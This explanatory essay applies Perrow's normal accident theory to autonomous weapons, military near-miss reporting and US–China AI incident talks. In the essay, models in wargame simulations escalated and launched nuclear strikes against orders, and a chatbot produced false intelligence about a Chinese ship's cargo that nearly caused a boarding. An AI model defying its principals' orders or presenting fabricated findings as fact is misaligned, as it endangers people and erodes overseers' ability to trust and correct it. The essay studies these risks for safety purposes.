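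Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These results are weak evidence about weapons, because they come from general-purpose models from those years role-playing governments. They suggest, however, that developers should not assume an automated adviser will calm a crisis.

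### What auditors and researchers have found

In 2018 GAO warned that automation and network connections were making American weapons more vulnerable to cyberattack. It reported that testers of weapons under development had routinely found weaknesses that could make a mission fail. Using fairly simple tools, testers had taken control of systems, largely unnoticed. Programme officials thought their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

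According to The Intercept (2018), the auditors believed that the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total because the tests were limited. WRAL reports that one alarm system correctly detected the testers, but it was always showing red and its operators had become used to ignoring it.

Later reports suggest that the problem has continued. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio critically disrupted missions during the 2023 fiscal year. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against AI, cyberattack and electronic warfare. In March 2026, DOT&E was still asking for help with gaps that prevented testers from confirming that weapons could withstand emerging threats. DOT&E also said it had too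 little data to judge how well US Cyber Command's main set of systems would work under cyberattack.

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the staff cuts at the office "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" it can provide, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

These findings show that weapons have had serious weaknesses, but not how often enemies have exploited them. None describes an enemy making an American weapon attack the wrong target. Scharre's worst case is a hack that starts the attacks and keeps the operators from stopping them. A ship's crew can physically disconnect a weapon on board, but people supervising one from a distance have to rely on software that the enemy may control.

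An enemy can also deceive a weapon without tampering with its software. Feldman and colleagues cite research in which a person fooled an image classifier by wearing a printed picture. Because that result dates from 2019 or earlier, it shows a kind of weakness but not how often current weapons would fail. Feldman and colleagues expected armed forces to continually look for such weaknesses in enemy AI.

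Russia and Ukraine have both jammed radio links and satellite navigation. False navigation signals can be more dangerous than jamming, because a weapon can be programmed to stop when it loses its signal but may continue if it receives a false position. A false signal could also cause the same error in every weapon in range that relies on it.

### Training, repairs and the meaning of "accident"

Armed forces expect deception and train for it. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2023 that American commands were making their exercises more realistic, which let its staff imitate more advanced cyber enemies, though it wanted more "red teams" to play the attackers. If crews treat jamming and decoys as ordinary conditions, like bad weather, Perrow's theory needs no change, because the enemy only adds to the conditions that may combine unexpectedly.

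But an enemy, unlike the weather, can adapt to a crew's training. When crews learn to recognise one decoy, the enemy has a reason to invent another. The enemy can also exploit whichever side of the always/never dilemma the designers have neglected. It can send decoys against a weapon that fires readily, or disguise its missiles as harmless objects if the weapon fires only on strong evidence. Training therefore answers Scharre's argument only for tricks that somebody has anticipated.

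High-reliability theorists could reply that combat reveals faults that go unnoticed in peacetime. Israeli crews measured the Patriot's clock error during a war, and an enemy's successful trick shows engineers what to repair. This is an advantage, but the enemy learns too. If a correction takes ten days to reach the field, as it did at Dhahran, the enemy has ten days to use the fault again. Perrow's theory would therefore need to account for which side learns faster, since the chance of an accident would depend on that as well as on complexity and coupling.

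Official definitions of an accident are broad enough to include failures caused by an enemy, although another reply is that these are attacks and should not count as accidents. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adopts the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a failure, which includes failures caused by jamming, decoys and cyberattacks. It defines an accident as a failure that causes unintended harm to people. By this definition, it would be an accident if an enemy took over a drone and turned it on its owners, because the owners did not intend the harm.

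The broad definition is useful to engineers, who have to guard against drone hijackings whether or not they count as accidents. The narrow definition is fairer for testing Perrow's theory, which was never designed to explain hijackings. Under the broad one, every successful enemy trick would count as evidence for the theory.

Some cases remain accidents even under the narrow definition. An enemy might jam a drone to protect a convoy, and the drone might then hit a hospital that neither side wanted to attack. Perrow's theory can accommodate this by treating the jamming as one of several small failures that combined.

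The exchange over the strait requires extending the theory further, because nobody intended the battle and no part failed. It looks like a normal accident only if the system includes both forces. That system has no common designer, no operator who can see all of it, and probably no investigator who could obtain both sides' records afterwards. Perrow wanted societies to redesign or give up their most dangerous systems, but neither government could redesign this one without the other's agreement.

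## How militaries learn from near-misses they keep secret

An enemy who learns of a fault in a weapon can exploit it, so armed forces have a good reason to keep their close calls secret. But secrecy can also keep the information from others in the same force who may need it to avoid the same trouble.

Near-misses are a poor guide to the overall risk of disaster, as the nuclear archives show, but they are more useful for checking whether a remedy works. Suppose a force has one mistaken engagement every five years, and its safeguards stop twenty more each year. If engineers halve the number of dangerous situations, the near-misses fall to ten a year. Two years of records before the change and two years after it would usually be enough to distinguish that drop from chance. Collecting as many accidents would take about 200 years before the change and 200 years after it.

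Comparing near-miss counts from before and after a change shows whether safety improved only if crews report the same share of near-misses both times. If crews had reported half of their twenty near-misses a year before the change and all ten afterwards, the count would be ten a year both times despite the improvement.

### How civil aviation collects near-misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

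The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, responded with a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were unlikely to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has received the reports instead since 1976, more than two million in all. Its analysts remove the names, alert the authorities to urgent hazards, and publish a newsletter and a searchable database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

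Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, argues that encouraging people to report more incidents sets off a cycle of improvement, which makes later incidents less severe and can eventually turn an organisation into a highly reliable one. But reporting only helps if somebody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Using data the FAA already had, the NTSB then found that in the previous three years or so, helicopters and airliners near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

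*Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), by the European safety association ESReDA, divides learning into five steps: reporting, analysis, planning a correction, making it, and checking that it worked. An organisation learns only if it completes all five. If it completed each step for 80 per cent of its near-misses, and the steps were independent, it would complete all five for only about a third.

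Analysts also need a way to pick out the serious cases. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* says that in American nuclear power, "near miss" refers to an internal problem that raises the risk of core damage enough for the regulator to send an inspection team. That threshold is imprecise, but it means someone outside the plant examines the event.

### What blocks learning in military organisations

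Sagan began *The Limits of Safety* by comparing what normal accident theorists and high-reliability theorists expect of organisational learning. He thought three things would keep military organisations from learning as well as high-reliability theorists expect.

Blame was one obstacle to learning from near-misses. An officer who reports a close call may start an inquiry that ends his career, while keeping quiet does him no harm if nobody was hurt. Even when superiors do hear of a mistake, they may only punish or retrain the person nearest to it. The psychologist Reason (1997) suggests that organisations keep doing this, even though it may not prevent the next accident, because being seen to act relieves their anxiety.

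*The Limits of Safety* describes parochial interest as one obstacle to learning from near-misses. A command that admits its alert procedures are dangerous may lose money or a mission to a rival. Its leaders may sincerely believe the procedures are safe, since evidence of danger would come from subordinates who also have something to lose by reporting it.

The last was secrecy, which Sagan thought kept information from people inside an organisation as well as from outsiders. Military staff see classified information only if their own work requires it. This limits the damage a spy can do, but it also means the crew of one bomber base may never hear what went wrong at another. Organisations can develop a similar problem without classifying anything. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for poor communication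 between the layers of NASA, which she thought had contributed to the loss of space shuttles.

The carriers that the Berkeley group studied handled blame rather well by praising sailors who stopped flight operations for good reason. This depended on everyone seeing what had happened. It is harder to reward an officer publicly for reporting an event that is kept secret.

### Thirty-two accidents or seven hundred

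In 1981 the Pentagon published a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Schlosser later used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain internal records showing at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents, involving about 1,250 weapons, between 1950 and 1968 alone.

The Pentagon's list was meant to cover accidents in a fairly strict sense, while the internal records also included lesser events, many of which could never have led to an explosion. The gap between the two figures therefore does not prove that officials hid hundreds of disasters. But near-misses would appear among the lesser events, and a researcher with only the public list would have had about one case for every twenty-two in the internal records.

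### The Chinese cargo ship

A more recent near-miss became public because four unnamed sources described it to CNN. The network reported on 18 September 2026 that false intelligence produced with an AI chatbot had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Central Command gave no immediate comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

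The analyst worked for Special Operations Command. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the intelligence concerned the ship's manifest and came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The analyst gave it to a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepts. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst did not catch the error.

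The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Commanders treated it like any other report and began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that military aircraft were already in the air.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They called the operation off after discovering that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

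According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. That seems a safer estimate than one source's claim that the report had "almost started a war", which is a single person's judgement. Several decisions still lay between a boarding and a war.

Parts of the case resemble a normal accident, even though no autonomous weapon was involved and people made every decision to act. The chatbot's mistake, the analyst's failure to check it and the commanders' trust in a familiar format were ordinary failures that became dangerous together. The second use of AI also made the doubtful answer from the first look like finished analysis and removed the clues that might have made a reader suspicious, an interaction that probably nobody had planned.

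Other parts of the case fit normal accident theory badly. Perrow's accidents happen in tightly coupled systems, but here officials had time to reconsider and could cancel the operation without losing much. The sequence was also easy to follow, since people believed a false report and acted on it. Chatbots are well known for making things up, so the initial failure was foreseeable. On the published account, this looks more like a component failure that passed through several weak checks than a system accident. If software had sent the same finding straight to a weapon, the system would have been much more tightly coupled, though the error would have been no more complex.

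The press accounts do not establish why somebody took a second look, but an internal inquiry could. The high-reliability school can claim the case as a success if commanders routinely recheck intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, but if one official just happened to feel uneasy, the error was caught by luck. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for checking AI output. If they are right, the analyst's command may have lacked a warning that another unit could have given it.

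### The case for keeping secrets

A complete public account of a near-miss can be dangerous. If a report identified the radio pulse that makes a weapon mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, an enemy could use it before engineers had repaired every weapon. An adversary can learn even from the account of the cargo ship that false information planted in public sources might reach American commanders through a chatbot.

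Secrecy can also help investigators learn. After a serious accident, the American services usually hold two inquiries. A safety investigation aims only to prevent another accident. Its investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services cannot then use their statements to punish them. A separate legal or command investigation gathers evidence that the services can use for discipline and release to the public. The Navy's published reports on the Truman group's accidents are of the second kind.

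This protection is called safety privilege. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1984 in *United States v. Weber Aircraft*, a case that began after an Air Force pilot was badly hurt while ejecting. The makers of his equipment wanted the statements witnesses had given to the safety investigators. The court ruled unanimously that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release them.

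The argument for privilege is much the same as the argument for NASA's scheme. A mechanic who forgot a bolt is more likely to admit it if the admission can't lead to a court-martial. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can compare what witnesses said with what they would have said without that protection. The main difference is that NASA removes the names and publishes the reports, while the military often keeps both the names and the analysis to itself.

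A military could share the lesson of a near-miss while keeping sensitive details secret. If a chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo, the military could tell everyone who uses a chatbot about the error, that the report's format had hidden it, and which check found it, without naming the ship, the analyst or the intercepts. For a weapon fault, it could share the general lesson widely but send the exact conditions that cause it only to engineers and the crews at risk. This would not work for every fault, since some warnings are useless without the details an enemy wants.

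### What audits of military safety found

Outside reviewers have found problems at several of ESReDA's steps. In 2018 GAO reported that the services' safety centres did not record aviation accidents in a consistent form, which made it hard to compare causes across the department. For example, the Army might have solved a problem that the Navy still had, and neither could easily have learned this from the records.

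Congress also set up a National Commission on Military Aviation Safety. In 2020 it reported that accidents outside combat between 2013 and 2018 had killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft, at a cost of more than $9 billion. It recommended a joint council to coordinate safety across the services, and Congress created one the following year. The department still needed a new body for this decades after civil aviation had begun pooling its reports, which supports Sagan's view of rival organisations. High-reliability theorists could point out that the services collect and study a great deal of information, and that the Air Force has a confidential reporting programme modelled on the airlines'.

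The services also grade accidents mainly by injuries and the cost of damage, and the grade helps determine how thoroughly they investigate. The cargo ship incident hurt nobody and broke nothing, so it would probably have had no grade. Even when the services collect near-misses, they may not act on them. Patriot's IFF had performed badly in exercises for years before a battery shot down the Tornado.

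### Where military AI incidents go unrecorded

Two of the best-known public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both rely largely on news reports. They can include the cargo ship only because sources told CNN about it. Those sources also mentioned earlier errors, which neither collection can include until somebody describes them. A count of military cases in either collection therefore mostly measures leaks and official announcements.

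The European Union's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company might have to report a failure in a civilian product but not the same failure in a military version.

Allies already tell one another about some faults. In 1991, Israel sent its recordings of the Patriot clock error to the American office that could correct it. Rivals have much less reason to share such information, but they have sometimes agreed to warn each other. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The notice was meant to keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it did not have to explain the fault.

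A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could misread an AI malfunction as a deliberate attack. She proposes narrow measures, including exercises on AI risks and a way to communicate about incidents.

### The American and Chinese channel

The first attempt at such talks went badly. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI, but the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says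 the channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

The US and China resumed talks on AI in 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

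After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, both governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold further talks in or by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what information they would exchange.

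Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

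These examples hardly involve weapons, and the channel probably would not have covered the cargo ship. American forces stopped before they reached it, so China had no incident to ask about, and Washington would have had to volunteer an embarrassing story about its own intelligence. If the boarding had gone ahead, an explanation might have helped calm the crisis. But China might not have believed it, because a government that had boarded the ship on purpose could also blame a chatbot.

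Both sides would also have to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

On 10 November Bessent again described the direct channel as agreed and said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation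 on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

By 1 December the two governments were arguing over computer chips and the treatment of American companies in China, though their leaders were still expected to meet in Miami later that month, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Apparently, neither government had said that the channel was open.

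## Where autonomous weapon networks fall on Perrow's chart

Armed forces publish few of their near-misses, so outsiders have to judge most autonomous weapons by their design. Perrow's chart allows this because a system's place on it depends on how its parts connect and how much time people have to act, not on its accident record. *Accidents, Normal* lists eight signs of interactive complexity and six of tight coupling. The table simplifies Perrow's wording slightly, and the weapon examples are not his.

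| Axis | Perrow's sign | Possible example in a weapon network |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Parts close together | Neighbouring radars interfere with each other |
| Complexity | Common-mode connections | Several weapons navigate by the same satellite signal |
| Complexity | Interconnected subsystems | A fault can pass from a maintenance computer to a launcher |
| Complexity | Limited substitutions | Only one kind of sensor can identify the target |
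| Complexity | Feedback loops | A radar reacts to a drone's jamming, and the drone reacts to the radar |
| Complexity | Multiple, interacting controls | A launcher fires because of its own setting and a firing mode chosen elsewhere |
| Complexity | Indirect information | The crew sees a symbol instead of the aircraft |
| Complexity | Limited understanding | Engineers cannot explain why a neural network took a tractor for a tank |
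| Coupling | No delay possible | An incoming missile will hit within a minute |
| Coupling | Fixed order of steps | The software always goes straight from detection to attack |
| Coupling | Only one method | No other weapon or tactic can stop the threat |
| Coupling | Little slack in supplies, equipment and people | One tired crew covers the whole area |
| Coupling | Backups only where designers put them | The crew has nothing else to consult if the built-in sensors fail |
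| Coupling | Few substitutions, all designed in | The crew cannot use a spare radar that the software does not support |

Perrow doesn't weight these signs or say how many of them make a system "complex". The two axes also overlap, because limited substitutions count towards both.

The last two signs of complexity concern people as much as equipment. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447, whose airspeed sensors froze over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and within eleven seconds the pilots had worked out that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots kept misreading what it was doing until it stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation that the pilots could not understand.

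Perrow put nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning in the complex, tightly coupled quarter of his chart, along with nuclear plants. The false alarm of November 1979 shows why early warning belongs there. *Machine Failing* reports that the last block of numbers on the real incoming messages had been "001" and the simulated data happened to begin with "002", a coincidence no designer could reasonably have predicted.

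Perrow put "military adventures" in the complex but loosely coupled quarter of his chart, with universities and research firms. Expeditions go wrong in many unexpected ways, but commanders can often wait, retreat or try something else. An army that automates its operations for speed may therefore give up this slack.

A system's position on the chart also affects who should control it. Czerwinski, in *Coping with the Bounds*, sets out Perrow's rules for all four quarters. Complex, loosely coupled systems work best with decentralised authority, and linear, tightly coupled ones with centralised authority. Linear, loosely coupled systems can work with either. Neither suits systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which is the dilemma Perrow saw at Three Mile Island.

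### Six cases

The ratings below apply Perrow's signs to six kinds of weapon or network. They are judgements, and another person could reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Case | Complexity | Coupling | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile such as HARM | Low | High | It flies alone towards a radar the operator has in mind, and hits within minutes |
| Loitering munition such as Harpy | Low to medium | High | It also works alone, but it meets many more objects, and its operators may be unable to recall it |
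| Automated ship or land air defence | High | High in automatic mode, medium if a person must approve | Radars, IFF, firing modes and displays affect one another, and the crew may have about a minute |
| Drones without data links | Low to medium | High within each drone, low between drones | The recognition software is hard to understand, but one drone cannot pass its error to another |
| Coordinated swarm | High | Medium to high | The drones react to one another and can spread an error quickly, though one can replace another |
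| Kill web | High | Low to high, depending on how long commanders wait | Shared data create hidden connections, and speed may leave no time to use the alternative routes |

A homing missile can be very dangerous, but it rates low on complexity, so it belongs near the dams on Perrow's chart. Central control suits it because a commander can restrict its use before launch and nobody can usefully improvise afterwards.

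Air defence has the best-documented rating, thanks to cases such as the Patriot's shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003. Researchers outside Perrow's following also call such systems complex. Rochlin, a member of the Berkeley group, presented the 1988 shootdown as a failure of control in a complex, large-scale military system in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990).

Requiring a person's approval loosens the coupling only if the person has time to think. Scharre compares a supervised machine with a self-driving car that has a steering wheel. An attentive driver in a slow car can prevent some accidents, but at motorway speed in dense traffic the wheel gives "merely the illusion of control". A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado even though an operator had to approve the launch.

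The swarm and the kill web are harder to rate because they have many spare parts and routes, which ought to loosen the coupling. However, Perrow associates loose coupling with substitutes that happen to be available, and tight coupling with those that designers have provided. One drone can replace another only in ways its software allows. By that standard, a web is more tightly coupled than its number of routes suggests, unless its users can also improvise connections that nobody planned.

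### Time to correction

Scharre's idea of damage potential measures how much harm a failure would do, which Perrow's chart does not. Damage potential depends on how long a failing weapon goes uncorrected, how large its warhead is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

Scharre compares HARM and Harpy with two hypothetical drones that could use the same seeker and software. Both drones carry several missiles and return to base to rearm. One needs an operator's approval for each target, while the other attacks without it. He suggests that such a drone might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam for thousands of miles.

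Some invented numbers show how these differences add up. Suppose each weapon finds no real targets, but its software mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy radar once every ten hours on average. Each drone flies for 24 hours with four missiles. The first drone's operator rejects nine out of ten mistaken targets and ends the mission after one wrong attack. The chance of at least one wrong attack in *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10) without an operator and 1 − e^(−*t*/100) with one.

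| Weapon | Time searching | Chance of a wrong attack | Average wrong attacks per launch | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 0.7% | 0.007 | 1 |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 22% | 0.22 | 1 |
| Drone that needs approval | 24 hours | 21% | 0.21 | 1 |
| Drone that attacks on its own | 24 hours | 91% | 2.3 | 4 |

With the same software, the autonomous drone makes about 300 times as many wrong attacks per launch as the HARM. The real gap would probably be wider, because a HARM's operator aims it at a known or likely radar and its seeker detects little else. A drone with an operator can search for a whole day at about the same risk as a Harpy that searches for two and a half hours.

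The operator is useful as a fail-safe even if he approves every target without checking. The chance of a wrong attack rises to 91 per cent, but there will be at most one if he notices it and stops the drone.

Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with the point that an armed machine that ignores orders could also disrupt operations without attacking anything. Friendly forces would have to avoid it, as they would a minefield laid by accident.

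Perrow thought disasters were rarer than accidents because so many conditions have to coincide. *Accidents, Normal* notes that hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of a disaster like Bhopal for decades, yet only one had happened. The American government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad if other conditions had been present, such as a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. Weapons have less of this protection, since their users deliberately send explosives towards people and equipment. But a mistaken attack does little harm if it hits an empty building, so there are fewer disasters than mistaken attacks.

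### The drones in use in Ukraine

Drones near Bakhmut have reportedly killed soldiers without an operator's guidance, though reports differ on the date. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. If nobody was guiding these drones when they struck, nobody could have corrected them in their last moments, which made each one tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

The drones were barely connected to one another, however. Without a data link, an operator can't stop a drone, but the drone also can't pass a false target to others. Many drones may still make the same mistake separately because they share a software fault, which is a common-mode failure rather than a chain reaction.

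The deaths in Zaporizhzhia would count as an accident only if nobody meant to attack civilians. Even then, a single wrong classification would be a component failure. These cases are good evidence that drones of this kind can kill and are hard to correct, but almost no evidence of how a large network would behave.

### The claim that military AI fits the theory

Several writers place military AI in general in the complex, tightly coupled quarter of Perrow's chart. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argues that AI is one of the technologies that spread quickly across sectors or have to operate in competitive conditions. He says users of these technologies have to balance caution against performance while they are still finding out what is safe. *Machine Failing* quotes his prediction that normal accident problems will be "particularly acute in military AI applications".

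In its 2016 paper on accidents, which *Machine Failing* credits to Borrie, UNIDIR judged that autonomous weapons would probably be "both highly complex and very tightly coupled". It expected feedback loops that operators could only infer, and events too fast for them to handle.

Elsewhere the paper claims more narrowly that at least some autonomous weapons would fit the description or form part of a larger system that does. This is easier to defend because simple weapons such as Harpy don't contradict it. UNIDIR also describes machine-learning systems as tightly coupled because many rely on a single opaque network. But opacity is a sign of complexity, and it adds to the coupling only if the weapon acts on the network's output before anyone can question it.

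Scharre applies the theory to modern military systems in general, but he thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled conditions. This fits the low complexity ratings for weapons that work alone.

As early as 1996, Czerwinski suggested that the "digitized battlefield" of the US Army's Force XXI plan might be complex and tightly coupled, and he called its future problematic if so. He based his argument on how the Army would be organised and connected, not on autonomous weapons. A network can therefore have this risky combination while people still make every decision to fire, and removing them mainly tightens the coupling.

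### Three objections

Critics can fairly say that there is no agreed way to measure either axis. Size is easy to count but a poor substitute. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the F-35 had more than 20 million lines of code, and that rigorous testing could cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. At those rates, 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. This figure counts possible component failures but doesn't show how many of them could combine.

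Complexity and coupling can be measured to some extent. *Accidents, Normal* cites 1999 work by Wolf and Berniker that did so in the petroleum industry. Perrow, who was not a neutral judge, thought it supported and even extended his theory. Such a study would be harder for armed forces because it needs many similar installations with comparable accident records.

People also tend to judge how well a system fits the theory after it has failed. UNIDIR's examples of disasters in complex, tightly coupled systems include Chernobyl and *Challenger*, neither of which Perrow accepted as a system accident. An investigator who looks hard enough can find interactions behind almost any failure. If a HARM hit the wrong radar, someone could blame an interaction between the terrain, the weather and a rare signal, and reclassify the missile as complex.

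The remaining objection is that most accidents have simpler causes. In a 1999 article, "The Limits of Normal Accident Theory", the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the theory applies to only a small class of accidents. Perrow largely conceded this, since he considered component failures far more common than the accidents his theory describes. *Machine Failing* treats the Patriot's failure at Dhahran as an accident with a simpler cause in a complex, tightly coupled system.

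This objection limits what the ratings can predict. A high rating on both axes means a system can have normal accidents, but most of its accidents may still come from known faults, poor training or tired crews. An armed force that bought a well-designed network and neglected those causes would probably have more accidents than one that managed a worse design carefully.

### Which ratings hold

The most reliable ratings rest on a lack of connections between weapons. An engineer can confirm from the design, without waiting for an accident, that a HARM does not exchange targets with other missiles and that a drone without a data link cannot pass false information to its neighbours. The rating of these weapons as tightly coupled is equally reliable, because it depends on flight times and on whether operators can recall them. If the drones in Ukraine began sharing targets, their ratings would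 have to move towards those of a swarm.

The rating of air defences as highly complex is nearly as secure. Some of the evidence comes from accidents, so hindsight may have influenced it, but the Army's exercises had exposed the Patriot's IFF problems before the 2003 shootdowns. Testers could check the rating by giving trained crews and engineers fifty unusual combinations of settings and asking them to predict what the system would do. If their predictions were nearly always right, "limited understanding" would no longer apply and the rating should come down.

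The complexity of a lone drone with learned recognition is less certain. The drone has few connections, but its neural network may react to combinations of light, dust and shape that nobody expected. Perrow wrote mainly about interactions between parts that people could identify. Counting interactions inside the neural network would raise the drone's complexity rating to high, while treating the network as a single unreliable component would leave it low.

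The coupling rating for swarms and kill webs is the least certain, and it matters most to the fear of a runaway network. Coupling depends on rules that commanders have not yet settled or may change in a crisis. An army could measure it in an exercise, without firing anything, by inserting a false track and timing how long people took to stop it. The network would have real slack if the weapons waited longer than people usually needed, such as 60 seconds when people needed 20. If the weapons didn't wait long enough, the network's many routes would be little help.

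To reduce hindsight bias, two teams could rate each system separately before it entered service. If they often disagreed, the signs would be too vague to use. If they agreed, the armed force could later compare their ratings with its accident record. Under Perrow's theory, unexpected combinations of small faults should cause a larger share of accidents in air defences and kill webs than in weapons that work alone. If the shares were about the same, the chart would be of little use for weapons.
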